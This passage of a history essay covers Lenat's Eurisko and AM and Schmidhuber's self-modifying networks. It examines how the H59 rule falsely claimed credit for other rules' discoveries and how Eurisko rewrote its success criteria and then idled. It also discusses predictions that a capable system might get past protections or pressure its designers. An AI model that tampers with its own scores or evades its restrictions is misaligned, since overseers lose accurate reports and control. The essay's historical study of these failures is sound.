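Eurisko could tell the two kinds of rule apart because each unit recorded its creator. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it estimated the harm the deletions would do. If it had worked through the machine-made rules in random order, it would on average have deleted half of the others before reaching the one responsible. Lenat's wording doesn't make clear whether Eurisko had already deleted some good rules, and he doesn't say whether he restored any.

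The outcome also depended on the rule's exact wording, since a heuristic with one more condition, exempting itself, would have survived and kept deleting other rules. A program that makes many small variants of its rules may well produce such a variant, which would outlast the version that deletes itself. Eurisko had no safeguard against this, and Lenat credits its escape to luck.

### How the stories changed

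Later writers have retold both stories many times, usually with small changes. In Johnson's (1984) *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the rule looks for the concepts with the highest Worth and inserts its name in their MyCreator slots. Lenat's paper refers to conjectures rather than concepts and does not name the slot. Johnson, a journalist, had interviewed Lenat, so the extra detail may be correct. Johnson's own interpretation is that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat".

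Miller and Drexler write that H59 listed itself as a creator of interesting heuristics. If that is right, H59 received partial credit for the rules that made discoveries, and perhaps for everything those rules found later. Miller and Drexler also give it the maximum score, and Wikipedia's article *Reward hacking* likewise gives it the "highest possible fitness level". Lenat, however, wrote that 999 was nearly the highest score. The Wikipedia article dates the episode to around 1983, when Lenat published his account.

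Richard Forsyth's 1984 chapter *The Expert Systems Phenomenon* adds two details to the story of the other bug. In a passage reproduced by Kenyon, it says that Eurisko wrote the deletion rule because it noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, and that this rule was the first one it erased. The reason is plausible, given how many bad heuristics the program produced, but neither detail appears in Lenat's paper.

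A third story is often told with these two. A 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Human minds on Windows(?)*, quotes Lenat's recollection of leaving Eurisko on overnight and finding it "dead" in the morning. The program had changed its judging rules so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it then met its new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Lenat writes that he had to add a heuristic that forbade this and that Eurisko could not modify.

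*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) credits this passage to Lenat's 1983 paper, which does not contain it. The passage appears to be Lenat's own account, written with hindsight and naming no rules. If it is accurate, it is a purer case of a program changing its evaluator than H59 is, because Eurisko changed the standard of success itself in the overnight runs, while H59 only falsified the record of which rules had met that standard.

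### From one rule to a general danger

People still discuss H59 mainly because it seems to reveal a problem with any program that improves itself by following a score. The argument has four premises:

1. The program keeps or drops changes to itself according to a score.
2. Some of the changes open to it raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure.
3. Sooner or later the program tries one of these changes.
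4. No test outside the program's reach removes it.

The program will therefore keep the change and tend to favour others like it. Its resources may then go to rules that do nothing useful, while anyone who relies on the score believes the program is improving. If the program also controls something outside itself, the mistake can do harm there as well as waste computer time.

Lenat built the first premise into Eurisko, and he made the second true by letting rules write to the credit record. The fourth held until he protected some code. H59 supports the third premise most, because Eurisko found such a change early, though a sceptic might have expected it to be too rare for any real program to find. Eurisko's short slots may have helped, since the code for "add this name to that slot" is presumably short too.

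The argument doesn't apply to a program with a sound test that it cannot alter, because such a program doesn't meet the fourth premise. Lenat also doesn't report that Eurisko made fewer discoveries while H59 ranked highest, so the harm to its performance is an inference from how the program divided its time.

All of this evidence comes from Lenat, who wrote the program. He recounts only one incident but calls the trick a "generic type", which suggests that he saw it more than once or at least expected to. Miller and Drexler also cite his report that long runs of Eurisko consistently ended in infinite loops of one kind or another. When Yampolskiy looked for historical examples of wireheading, in which a machine stimulates its own reward instead of doing its task, he gave only two, H59 and the idle nights, both from Eurisko. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025)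 still described empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited.

H59 is one case, so it can show that a self-modifying program has corrupted its scores outside thought experiments, but not how often this happens. Anyone can look for the same mechanism in other programs, without relying on Lenat's memory, by checking whether a program's rules can write in the credit record and whether that record affects which rules run. Recent AI agents have also tampered with their scores, giving researchers newer cases to study.

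As far as anyone can tell, Eurisko also had no aim to deceive anyone, which counts against Johnson's remark about cheating. H59 contained no model of Lenat or of what he wanted. But none of the four premises refers to an aim. Miller and Drexler illustrate the general point with genes, which have no minds, though selection favours those that act as if they wanted to reproduce. Scoring likewise favours a rule that acts as if it wanted credit.

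If we accept this reply, the episode is not evidence that programs plan deceptions or hide what they are doing when someone looks. H59's score was so high that people examined it, and monitoring then revealed what it was doing. A rule that claimed credit for only one good conjecture in ten would have drawn less attention and might have lasted longer, though it would not have intended to escape notice either.

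The objection that most narrows the argument is that the fault lay in the bookkeeping. If Eurisko had recorded authorship automatically, H59 would not have received credit for other rules' discoveries, and the program could still have rewritten its heuristics. A program that never changes its own rules can also have a badly designed credit record. On this view, the episode is a lesson about careless record-keeping, and the self-modification was incidental.

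This is correct about the immediate cause. Lenat did not respond by giving up self-modification, and Eurisko continued to write heuristics. But in an ordinary program, a repaired record stays repaired until a person changes it. In Eurisko, before it had protected code, the rules could have edited the repair too, and the scoring would have favoured edits that undid it. H59 is therefore a reason to keep the bookkeeping out of the program's reach, but it does not show that a program should never rewrite its rules.

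A post announcing the 2025 paper on self-evaluation distinguishes wireheading from failures in which the measurement works but the objective is wrong, as when a simulated boat collects points by going round in circles. Wireheading, which the post treats as a special kind of reward hacking, involves interfering with the measurement itself. H59 is an example of such interference, and protected code is a sensible remedy for it. Protected code would not stop the boat from circling, because the objective would still be wrong.

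In *The basic AI drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) uses H59 to illustrate counterfeit utility, where a system obtains the sign of success without succeeding. In his version, a "parasite" rule searches for highly rated rules and lists itself among those that proposed them. But he expects sufficiently advanced systems to protect their measures of success from this kind of corruption. A system that predicts the results of a change and judges them by its current goals would reject a false claim of credit because it brings no new discoveries.

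Eurisko credited the names it found and relied on the totals, without predicting what it would lose. If Omohundro is right, H59 shows what can happen when a program is too simple to make that prediction, and more capable programs might avoid the mistake on their own. Yampolskiy doubts this and considers the problem unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.

Yampolskiy also doubts that Lenat's repair would keep working. He thinks a reward function the program cannot access will probably be enough for early systems and for any that remain below human ability. A much more capable system might get past the protection or get someone else to remove it, and it might put pressure on its designers if it realised that they had restricted it. Denying it access to part of its own code could also make it less able than an unrestricted rival. Yampolskiy offers no experimental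 evidence for these predictions, and the H59 case doesn't show whether he or Omohundro is right, because Eurisko could neither foresee the effects of its edits nor plan a way around a barrier.

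## How much of Eurisko's success was its own, and why the work stopped

The best-known evidence that Eurisko worked comes from the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships and the fleets then fight. The publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, ran national tournaments on the July 4 weekends of 1981 and 1982. Lenat reports winning both with fleets that he and Eurisko had designed, although he had never played the game or watched anyone play it before the first tournament. Lenat was also editing Eurisko's rules, so it is harder to tell how much of this success came from the program rewriting them itself.

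### Designing a fleet

Lenat considered most of the battles tactically trivial because the designs of the two fleets largely decided the result. A ship has about 50 parameters, such as armour, fuel and agility, and a fleet can include up to 100 different ships. If every parameter had just ten possible values, there would be about 10⁵⁰ ways to build one ship. The game's designers had used linear programming, a standard method for getting the most out of a fixed budget, and concluded that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships. Most entrants brought similar fleets, and Lenat gave Eurisko one to start from.

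He also typed in 146 units describing the game, including weapons, types of damage and three heuristics for running simulated battles. Eurisko then altered fleets, threw out illegal ones, and simulated battles between the rest. After each battle it listed the differences between the two sides and wrote several rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. If the winning fleet had thicker armour and more ships, for example, Eurisko might propose "more armour is better" and "more ships are better", and check both against its records of earlier battles. If both rules passed, it would design one fleet using only the first and another using only the second, and simulate a battle between them.

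The changes were random at first, but the new rules increasingly guided them. The ships became slower and better armoured, and large numbers of small missile weapons replaced the big guns. Eurisko eventually wrote a general rule that the best choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100, and most of them had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum.

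Eurisko found some of the oddest designs by accident. In one simulation, a terrible fleet lost every ship except a tiny, agile, unarmoured lifeboat that the enemy could not hit. Eurisko made a rule to include one such ship. It then looked for something that could destroy a ship like this, in case an opponent had one too, and added that as well.

In a typical tournament battle, the enemy's fleet fell from 20 ships to 15, then 11, and two exchanges of fire later to 1, while Eurisko's fell from 96 to 81, then 70, then 46.

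Eurisko had found loopholes in the game's rules, and Lenat did not think it had learned much about real navies. For example, a hit on the crew reduces it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 falls to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, among other things banning repairs to damaged ships. Many of Eurisko's best designs were now illegal or useless, but Lenat reports that most of its general rules about the game still held. The near-extreme rule soon led to a ship with practically no defence, which had a key role in the new fleet. Most of the 1981 ships had been slow and heavily armoured, whereas most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. The second win is better evidence of learning than the first because the program could not reuse its old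 fleet, although Lenat had also had a year to learn the game.

### Lenat as a guard

Eurisko worked on the fleets for about 1,300 hours of processor time, mostly overnight, on one or more Xerox computers. Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, or roughly a hundred times in all. He deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the win "60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and thought neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as valuable, while he identified the rest and caught flawed rules that Eurisko would have taken far too long to correct.

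These percentages are only an impression. In *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, one contributor, who admits to knowing nothing about the game, argues that even 40 per cent probably gives Eurisko too much credit, because Lenat was promoting his software, and that Eurisko was a tool for doing tedious simulations. Still, Lenat had shaped the search before it began by choosing the starting fleet and the vocabulary. People also guided Eurisko's work in chip design. The Stanford engineer James Gibbons soon decided that it was working at too low a level, and the team switched it from individual charge carriers to whole conduction paths.

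Lenat's culling was also one of Eurisko's safeguards, because he was outside the code that heuristics could edit. He could delete a rule however high its Worth was, and a bad rule usually had only one night to do damage before he saw it. But he relied partly on the program's own scores, and H59's score of 999 had at first impressed him and his colleagues. Rewarding the rules he understood would also have favoured readable rules over any that worked for obscure reasons.

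Eurisko needed someone outside it because its battle simulator was not a secure test. Lenat had stored the rules of combat in ordinary units, which heuristics could edit. One of his hand-written heuristics, H62, projected the winner of an unfinished battle, for instance when one side's advantage kept growing. If an edit made H62 compare the number of ships instead of their strength, fleets of a hundred useless ships would win simulated battles, and Eurisko would write rules for building more of them. Lenat doesn't report anything like this in the war game, or say whether his protected code covered the simulator.

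The program could not alter the tournament, however. A fleet that won in simulation only because the simulator was corrupted would probably have lost to human opponents under the published rules. But the tournament took place once a year and tested only the finished fleet, so a rule like H59 could have stayed in the program, wasting time and receiving credit, while the fleet still won.

Lenat reports no run that would separate his contribution from the program's, such as one in which he left Eurisko alone for the same number of hours, or one in which he kept inspecting it but stopped it from changing its heuristics. Having a computer was not enough, since the designers' own computer analysis had recommended the wrong fleet. But that analysis used linear programming, which copes badly with parts that interact. Plain mutation and selection, without any new heuristics, might have done much better.

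### What supports the tournament story

Lenat's 1981 win is well supported, though *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's attempt to check the Eurisko story, has a point when it calls the story "definitely drifting into the legend and folklore territory". Lenat cites a report of the win in the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, a Traveller magazine. Munn, Clark and colleagues discussed that report on a mailing list in 1995 (*HG Starships*). Clark had found Lenat's winning fleet in the magazine's tenth issue, which called it the "most unique" fleet and did not mention a computer. The report therefore confirms that Lenat won and which fleet he used, but not how he designed it.

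Another player in the discussion posted a full listing, and its numbers and tonnages agree with Clark's description of the printed one almost exactly.

| Class | Ships | Tons each | Agility | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | 131 |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | 170 |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | missing |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | 263 |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | 19 |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | 2 |

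The total is 96, and the main class has the agility that Lenat gives. Other details match in ways that would be hard to arrange afterwards. Lenat writes that most ships carried a single laser just to absorb damage. Hans Rancke-Madsen, one of the players, similarly suspected from the listing that the feeble extra weapons served as armour, since the defender could choose which system in a category a hit destroyed. Another player, Kenneth Hagler, was puzzled that the Garters were heavily armed when their label suggested tankers. In one of his 1983 papers, Lenat had described using warships as fuel tankers.

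Other details fit less well. None of the listed crews is 101, although one figure is missing and Lenat doesn't say which year's fleet used that trick. The unhittable little ship is also hard to identify, since the agile Wasps carry weapons and the tiny Bees have an agility of 0. Hagler thought one entry contained a typing error, so there may be others. He also couldn't see how such a fleet had won, but Rancke-Madsen pointed out that Hagler's experience came from a campaign with many altered rules.

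The most useful document on how original the fleet was comes from Lenat's own files. It is a draft of rule changes filed in February 1982, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, in which Housman (1982) wrote that "Rocks" had won the first year's tournaments, instead of the sleek warships many people expected, and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. This fits Lenat's fleet, whose main class collins355 describes in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* as armoured planetoids with missiles. But Housman writes of tournaments in the plural, and Lenat himself says that a similar, less extreme fleet came second in 1981. Unless that player also had a program like Eurisko, at least one person had worked out most of the winning design without it.

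In the final against that fleet, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave his unhittable ship in front, withdraw the others for repairs, and start the battle again, as many times as he needed to. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered. Some critics object that under the tournament rules a fleet with no working weapons had lost, which would have ruined the plan. Pete, a player who looked into the contests about 35 years later, found conflicting accounts of whether special tournament rules applied. Housman complains that some games had gone on for more than 400 turns without a result, so the threat of an endless battle was at least believable.

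The evidence for the 1982 contest is thinner. Pete had a listing of the 1981 fleet but was still asking whether one existed for 1982. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, but he evidently had Housman's draft of possible changes five months earlier.

Lenat also told Johnson that the organisers had asked him not to come back, and had said they would end the tournaments if he won again in 1983. Yet in the paper he revised in October 1982, three months after his second win, he described the coming rule changes and looked forward to the new challenge. The organisers may have asked him later. This account depends on Lenat's word, and some Traveller players say the organisers dispute it.

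Several details also vary between accounts. Lenat's 1982 paper puts the typical loss at about a third of his main ships, while his 1983 figures imply about half the fleet. Johnson reports some 10,000 simulated battles before the first win. Given the 1982 paper's figure of about 500 hours of computing, that is three minutes a battle, near the bottom of Lenat's range of 2 to 30 minutes. Metz, in *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, reports that several hundred players gathered for the 1981 tournament, but a six-round knockout has room for only 64. In 2009 Lenat told the writer Malcolm Gladwell that his ships had no defence and no mobility, which describes neither the armoured fleet of 1981 nor the fast one of 1982.

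These discrepancies are ordinary for a story retold for decades, and they don't cast much doubt on the 1981 win. But they are a good reason to trust the 1983 paper and the fleet listing over later versions, and to avoid basing arguments about self-improving programs on the more colourful details.

### The recovered code

Lenat said in later years that he had not kept a copy of either AM or Eurisko. But the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had backed up its computers, and the backups from 1972 to 1990 are now part of Stanford University Libraries' *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory Records*. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that in November 2023 a search for unusual filenames in Lenat's thesis led to his old directory, which contained files for AM, Eurisko and Traveller. A password had protected the files until Lenat's death that year.

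A programmer called seveno4 then got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley, a current version of Interlisp. Anyone can now download Lenat's recovered source and start the program with a few commands. This rules out the suspicion that the papers had no working program behind them, but it doesn't confirm that the program made the discoveries they report.

Eurisko looks more modest in the log of a run on 29 March 1981. It applied the heuristic H1, which specialises whatever is only sometimes useful, to H1 itself and produced five variants. Two look for indirect applications of a concept instead of all applications, one proposes a different kind of task, one changes a number in the command that prints a message, and one replaces the name H1 with H1-1 at one point in the rule's code. Eurisko also scrambled the words in another heuristic's short description, then detected that the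 resulting unit was effectively a duplicate and marked it for deletion.

The log also contains sentences saying that Eurisko "has recognized the value" of looking for new concepts. This text is stored in a slot of H1, with a gap for the name of whatever H1 is examining, so it isn't evidence of insight. Variants of H1 would continue to print the same text.

Nobody who has described the files or the reruns has reported finding H59, but the log helps explain how such a rule was possible. When H1 adds a task to the agenda, its code attaches a note crediting H1. Heuristics could therefore write their own names into the credit record as a normal part of their work, and the change from H1 to H1-1 shows that Eurisko's edits could alter the names inside a rule. A similar edit to the credit note would have credited a different rule. H59 needed more than that, since it put its name on other rules' discoveries,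 but it did not need a new kind of access.

The reruns have not tested the tournament story either. The Traveller forum post *eurisko lives*, from the year after Lenat's death, says that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller part later. With those files, someone could give the program Lenat's starting fleet and leave it running without any culling, which would be the first real check on his 60/40 estimate. A faithful rerun of AM may be harder. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that the file of concepts is much newer than the others and that the program may need an older version.

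### Critics and a partial rebuild

In the 1980s, other researchers had to judge Lenat's programs mainly from his papers. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) that AM's performance was impressive, but that the published account left its techniques obscure and gave other researchers little to build on.

Lenat and Brown answered in the same volume of the journal, crediting AM's success to the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. They also asked where the meaning of AM's concepts resides. Their answer was substantial and conceded that the heuristics did not fully explain AM's success, but it didn't give other researchers a way to check.

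In *Discovery Systems* (1986), Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, describes Cyrano, his reimplementation of Eurisko. He had talked to Lenat and spent some hours with Eurisko running at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, so he is one of the few outside witnesses. His prototype copied most of Eurisko's control structure and representation, and it duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. This is decent support for AM but little evidence about Eurisko's own claims, because Haase doesn't report Cyrano designing fleets or circuits.

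Rebuilding AM also showed Haase how much a human reader had added to its most famous discovery. After AM loosened its equality test to compare only size, an operation called CANONIZE looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size became equal. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so that (a b c) and (x y z) both became (T T T). Lenat named these lists "Numbers". In a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) points out that AM had never formed the concept of all lists with three elements. It had produced a row of Ts, and Lenat saw that it could stand for 3.

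AM used CANONIZE once. CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple ways of altering lists, so it had nothing to work on after AM moved on to numbers. Haase thought failures like this helped explain why AM stalled. His remedy was closure, meaning that a discovery program must be able to take apart and build on whatever it produces.

This diagnosis differs from Lenat's, and it bears on whether a program needs to rewrite its own rules. Lenat hoped that heuristics about heuristics would keep the program's rules suited to its new concepts. Haase suggests that this failed to the extent that the program judged its representations only by how well its heuristics performed. In his view, Lenat's later heuristics expressed the same general principles that Cyrano had built in from the start. Haase still kept self-modification in his design because he expected any fixed way of searching to become less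 effective as the number of concepts grew. By March 1987, Cyrano had not advanced far enough to show how it should choose between promising and useless concepts.

In *Lenat's AM program*, Tom Dietterich (1987), a computer scientist at Oregon State University, lists three explanations that Lenat had given for the success and failure of his programs. Lenat first pointed to the heuristics, then to the representation, and by 1987 to the amount of everyday knowledge in the machine. Dietterich thought that nobody had yet done the experiments needed to test these explanations rigorously. More than ten years after AM, researchers still did not know why it had worked.

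Dietterich hypothesized that AM's operations for combining concepts produced so many interesting results that even a brute-force search would find them with a tolerable amount of computation. If so, neither the heuristics nor the Lisp code mattered very much. He cites a program by Weimin Shen at Carnegie Mellon University that applied a set of such operations blindly. It found addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other operations without editing the code of a concept. Haase likewise calculated that multiplication was only one step away from AM's starting point and that finding divisors took five. He thought AM's real achievement was to define concepts such as numbers and primes, which then directed the rest of its search.

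Shen's result casts doubt on the idea that AM's power came from its heuristics, and it raises the same question about Eurisko. If the fleet designs were easy to reach by mutation and simulated battles, the new heuristics may have saved time without being essential. Haase praised Lenat for going back to AM's failures at all, which he considered new in artificial intelligence. Dietterich's complaint still stands, because Lenat responded to those failures by building a bigger program, when turning off parts of AM would have been a better way to find out what they did.

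### Common sense and Cyc

The third explanation on Dietterich's list comes from a 1987 paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a leading researcher on expert systems. They had expected processor time to be the ultimate limit on AM and Eurisko, and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations. Instead they concluded that such a program must start with "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine", meaning the ordinary knowledge that people share and seldom state.

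Four years earlier, Lenat had thought Eurisko did well at the war game partly because it lacked common sense, and so had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. The two views are compatible, because a game's rulebook defines everything that matters, and there a ship with two unnecessary crew members is a clever design. In most other subjects, a program has to identify which odd results are absurd. Lenat had done much of that for Eurisko himself, by reading through the night's heuristics and throwing out the bad ones.

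This explanation is plausible but as untested as the other two. A program with more everyday knowledge might have recognised that more of its concepts were useless, but that knowledge seems less likely to have stopped H59 from tampering with the credit record.

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer, largely by hand. According to White_Flame, he originally intended it as a knowledge assistant for Eurisko's discovery engine. *Note to Self* suggests that academic researchers had largely ignored the 1982 win and that the tournaments may even have hurt Lenat's chances of tenure, though this is a wargamer's guess. Whatever his reasons, he worked on Cyc for most of the next four decades.

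## Schmidhuber's first self-referential learners, 1987 to 1993

### Evolving the methods of evolution

While Lenat was building Cyc, Schmidhuber, a student in Munich, was taking a different approach to self-improving programs. His diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, finished in May 1987, takes ideas from Eurisko and from Haase's Cyrano. But one of its main proposals grew partly out of a lab course in which Schmidhuber, Dickmanns and Winklhofer had used a genetic algorithm to write Prolog programs.

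A genetic algorithm keeps a pool of candidates, tests them, and makes new candidates from those that did best. It either changes a candidate at random (mutation) or combines parts of two (crossover). These two methods never change, so after ten thousand generations the algorithm is no better at producing promising candidates from a given pair of parents than it was at the start. Schmidhuber considered mutation and crossover trivial and wanted the computer to evolve better methods, using a scheme he called meta-evolution. The bottom pool contains programs that work on the task, and the pool above it contains programs that modify them. A modifying program earns reward according to how well the programs it has modified perform.

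A small two-level version could work on mazes, with invented numbers here. The lower pool has 50 maze programs, each a list of instructions such as "step forward" or "if blocked, turn left". The upper pool has five editors, each of which takes a maze program and returns an altered copy. One editor replaces an instruction at random. Another repeats three consecutive instructions, which helps if they make up a useful manoeuvre. Each editor alters 20 maze programs, and the system tests every altered program on 10 mazes. On average, the random editor's versions escape from 0.8 fewer mazes than the originals and the repeating editor's versions escape from 0.3 more, so the system keeps the repeating editor and drops the random one.

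A fixed routine then makes variants of the repeating editor, such as one that repeats four instructions. To improve that routine as well, the designer needs a third pool of programs that edit editors, and so on without limit.

Scoring takes more maze runs at each level. In the example, scoring a maze program takes 10 runs and scoring an editor takes 200. If the system judges an editor of editors by 20 of the editors it produces, one score takes 4,000 runs, and a score at the next level takes 80,000. Lenat had run into a mild form of this problem when Eurisko tested new heuristics.

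### One language instead of many levels

The thesis also describes a second approach, without the stack. Schmidhuber argued that feeding some initial strategies back into themselves seemed to be the only way to get a system to improve its own learning. The system would need a description of itself that let it inspect and change all its relevant parts, and some evolutionary pressure to make the changes sensible. A single self-referential language would replace the separate pools, so the same code could work on a maze at one moment and rewrite other code, or itself, at the next. Lenat had done much the same when he let heuristics work on heuristics.

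Schmidhuber called his self-referential designs PSALMs, short for prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms. He now describes them as an early form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to collect as much reward as it can. For his thesis he implemented a simple language that could extend itself, and put it under pressure to organise itself. He reported a few results but conceded that none showed a concrete case of self-reference.

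Removing the levels makes credit assignment harder. In the two-level example, each program has one job and is scored on it. In a single language, a piece of code may contribute only by rewriting another piece, which later rewrites a third, which gets the program out of the maze. The catalogue entry for *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* lists the bucket brigade, one possible solution, among its keywords. In this method, a rule that earns reward passes some of it back to the rule that ran before it, which does the same. These transfers resemble those that Miller and Drexler proposed for Eurisko a year later.

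A bucket brigade can assign credit along a chain of rules that trigger one another, but it cannot trace the delayed effects of a change to the learning procedure. In 1995 Schmidhuber admitted that he had provided no convincing global method of credit assignment for the self-referential languages of 1987. He had none that satisfied him until the success-story algorithm.

### A network that can address its own weights

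In the early 1990s Schmidhuber tried to build the single level out of a neural network. A neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections, and each unit holds a number called its activation. To update a unit, the network multiplies the activation of each unit feeding into it by the connection's weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a recurrent network, units also feed back into one another, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. Schmidhuber regarded the weights as the network's program, so a network that could change its own weights while running would be a program that rewrote itself.

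Schmidhuber gave each connection an address made of binary digits, as a computer does with its memory. Nine digits are enough for 512 connections. He pointed out that a network can't have a separate output unit for every weight, because each new unit brings new connections with it, so there are always more weights than units.

Even a very small network of this type needs most of them. Suppose it has one ordinary input, one ordinary output and one spare unit for intermediate results. It also needs these special units:

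| Special units | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Error input | 1 | receives the error in the latest output |
| Weight input | 1 | receives the value of the weight being read |
| Reading units | 9 | hold the address of the weight to read |
| Writing units | 9 | hold the address of the weight to change |
| Change unit | 1 | holds the amount to add to that weight |

That makes 3 inputs and 21 other units. Every unit connects to each of the 21, which gives 24 × 21 = 504 connections.

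Suppose that at step 10 the reading units hold the pattern 000101101, and that the weight with this address is 0.30. The network compares the pattern with all 504 addresses and calculates

value read at step *t* + 1 = sum over all weights of *g*(*d*²) × weight at step *t*,

where *d* is the distance between the pattern and the weight's address. The function *g* is 1 when the two match exactly and falls almost to zero when even one digit is wrong. At step 11, therefore, the weight input receives 0.30, and the error input receives the error in the output from step 10. Both numbers feed into the other units in the ordinary way. At step 12 the writing units might hold the same address and the change unit −0.05. The network then applies the rule

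new weight = old weight + change × *g*(*d*²),

where *d* is now the distance from the pattern in the writing units. At step 13 the weight is 0.25, and the others are practically unchanged.

If one of the reading units is at 0.5 instead of 0 or 1, the pattern lies halfway between two addresses and the network reads a blend of two weights. The function *g* is deliberately smooth because the training method depends on slight changes in the pattern producing slight changes in the result.

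The network is self-referential because its addresses cover every connection, including those that control reading and writing. In the small example, 456 of the 504 connections lead into the reading, writing and change units. If the network alters one of these, it may from then on pick different weights to change, or change them by larger amounts, like the maze program that replaced its 10 with a 50. Earlier researchers, including Schmidhuber, had trained one network to change the weights of another, but those designs had some weights that only the outside training procedure could change.

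### What the outside procedure trains

A network with random weights will change itself in random ways, so something has to teach it to make useful changes. Schmidhuber used gradient descent for this, the standard method for training neural networks. The trainer gives the network a sequence of inputs, with the desired output specified at some of the steps. A fixed formula squares the errors, adds them up over the sequence and halves the total. For each weight the network had at the start of the sequence, the procedure works out whether a slightly higher value would have raised or lowered that total, and then moves the weight a little in the better direction:

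new starting weight = old starting weight − learning rate × (rate at which the total error rises with that weight).

This method trains only the starting weights. The changes the network makes to itself during a sequence are lost when the next one begins.

The self-modifications are useful during a sequence, even though they are discarded afterwards. Suppose each sequence teaches a different conversion, such as miles to kilometres or pounds to kilograms, and the network receives its error after each attempt. No fixed set of weights gives the right answer for every conversion from the first attempt, but good starting weights would make the network adjust itself within a few attempts to the conversion it was given. The network would forget each conversion after its sequence, but over many sequences gradient descent would improve its ability to adjust, which is a learning procedure.

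The calculation takes a lot of memory and computation because the weights change during the sequence. It has to track how every starting weight affects every later weight, which means storing 504² (about 254,000) numbers for the small example. The work per step grows slightly faster than the square of the number of connections, so a network with ten times as many connections needs well over a hundred times the computation.

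This arrangement also protects the network from the kind of damage H59 did. The network can read its errors but can't write to them. It could weaken the connections from the error input and so ignore its mistakes, but they would still count in the formula, and gradient descent would tend to move the starting weights away from that behaviour. Schmidhuber also assumed that the network's outputs do not affect later inputs and targets, so it could not make its own task easier. A bad change takes effect at once and may ruin the rest of the sequence's outputs, but it can't survive into the next sequence, so the self-modification is guarded.

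### What the papers prove

Schmidhuber shows that a network of this kind could, in principle, run any learning algorithm on itself. A conventional computer repeatedly applies simple logical functions, and a recurrent network with suitable weights can imitate those functions. If the network has enough spare units and each input stays in place for enough steps, it can compute whatever a computer with limited time and memory can compute, including any computable rule for turning weights and errors into weight changes. So for every such rule, some network has starting weights that make it follow the rule.

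Schmidhuber doesn't show that gradient descent will find those weights. The procedure makes small improvements until no small step helps, so it can stop at a local minimum, a setting better than its neighbours but much worse than the best. He expects unusually many local minima because a small shift in an early weight can redirect all the later self-changes. He mentions a variant that should be less prone to this problem and need less computation to train.

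The papers report no experiments. In *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change* (1993), Schmidhuber calls the work a thought experiment and leaves testing for the future. Synced's *Toward Self-Improving Neural Networks* (2022) describes a lack of practical follow-up before a version that could run at a larger scale.

One could object that brains, which inspired the project, do not seem to look up individual connections by number. Schmidhuber agreed that he could not tell each of his 10¹⁵ synapses which value to take, but replied that the network has no concept of its *n*th weight either and only learns which activation patterns have which effects. He also thought other ways of selecting weights would work, so the objection affects his addressing scheme more than the idea of a self-modifying network.

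Schmidhuber was less satisfied with the training sequences. As one remedy, he suggested testing the final weights after each sequence against the best set so far and keeping them if they did better. He preferred a learner that needed no separate sequences and could divide one continuous stream of experience into useful lessons by itself. By 1995 he considered gradient descent unsuitable for this, partly because it depended on sequences that the trainer could repeat. A learner that starts afresh with each sequence can't judge a change by everything that has happened since.

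### Was his criticism of Eurisko fair?

Schmidhuber applied similar standards to other people's systems. In a footnote to his 1995 report, he granted that Lenat's Eurisko discovered some heuristics for discovering heuristics. But he objected that all the earlier approaches he knew of, including Lenat's, left many essential aspects of the system's behaviour unmodifiable, lacked a convincing global method of credit assignment, or both. He didn't specify which fault he found in Eurisko. In 1997 he and his colleagues added that Lenat's approach occasionally needed people to define which concepts were interesting.

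The complaint about unmodifiable behaviour does not fit Lenat's account well. Eurisko's control loop was a unit that heuristics could edit, and until H59 the heuristics had access to all the code. Lenat also describes heuristics that selected, and occasionally wrote, the routine for running other heuristics on a given task. If time was short, for example, such a routine would check early whether there was time to run each rule. Schmidhuber may not have had these details in mind. His report cites *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, in which Lenat (1983) leaves Eurisko's design to the next paper in the series.

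The complaint is more reasonable if it concerns changes that worked. Eurisko's edits to its control code always caused bugs, so in practice people had to keep that code as it was. But the complaint can't be simply that Eurisko had a fixed part, because Schmidhuber's own network had a fixed error formula and training procedure, and he thought something like them was unavoidable. His fixed part compared results, whereas Eurisko's main loop mostly scheduled work and left the judging to heuristics that other heuristics could edit.

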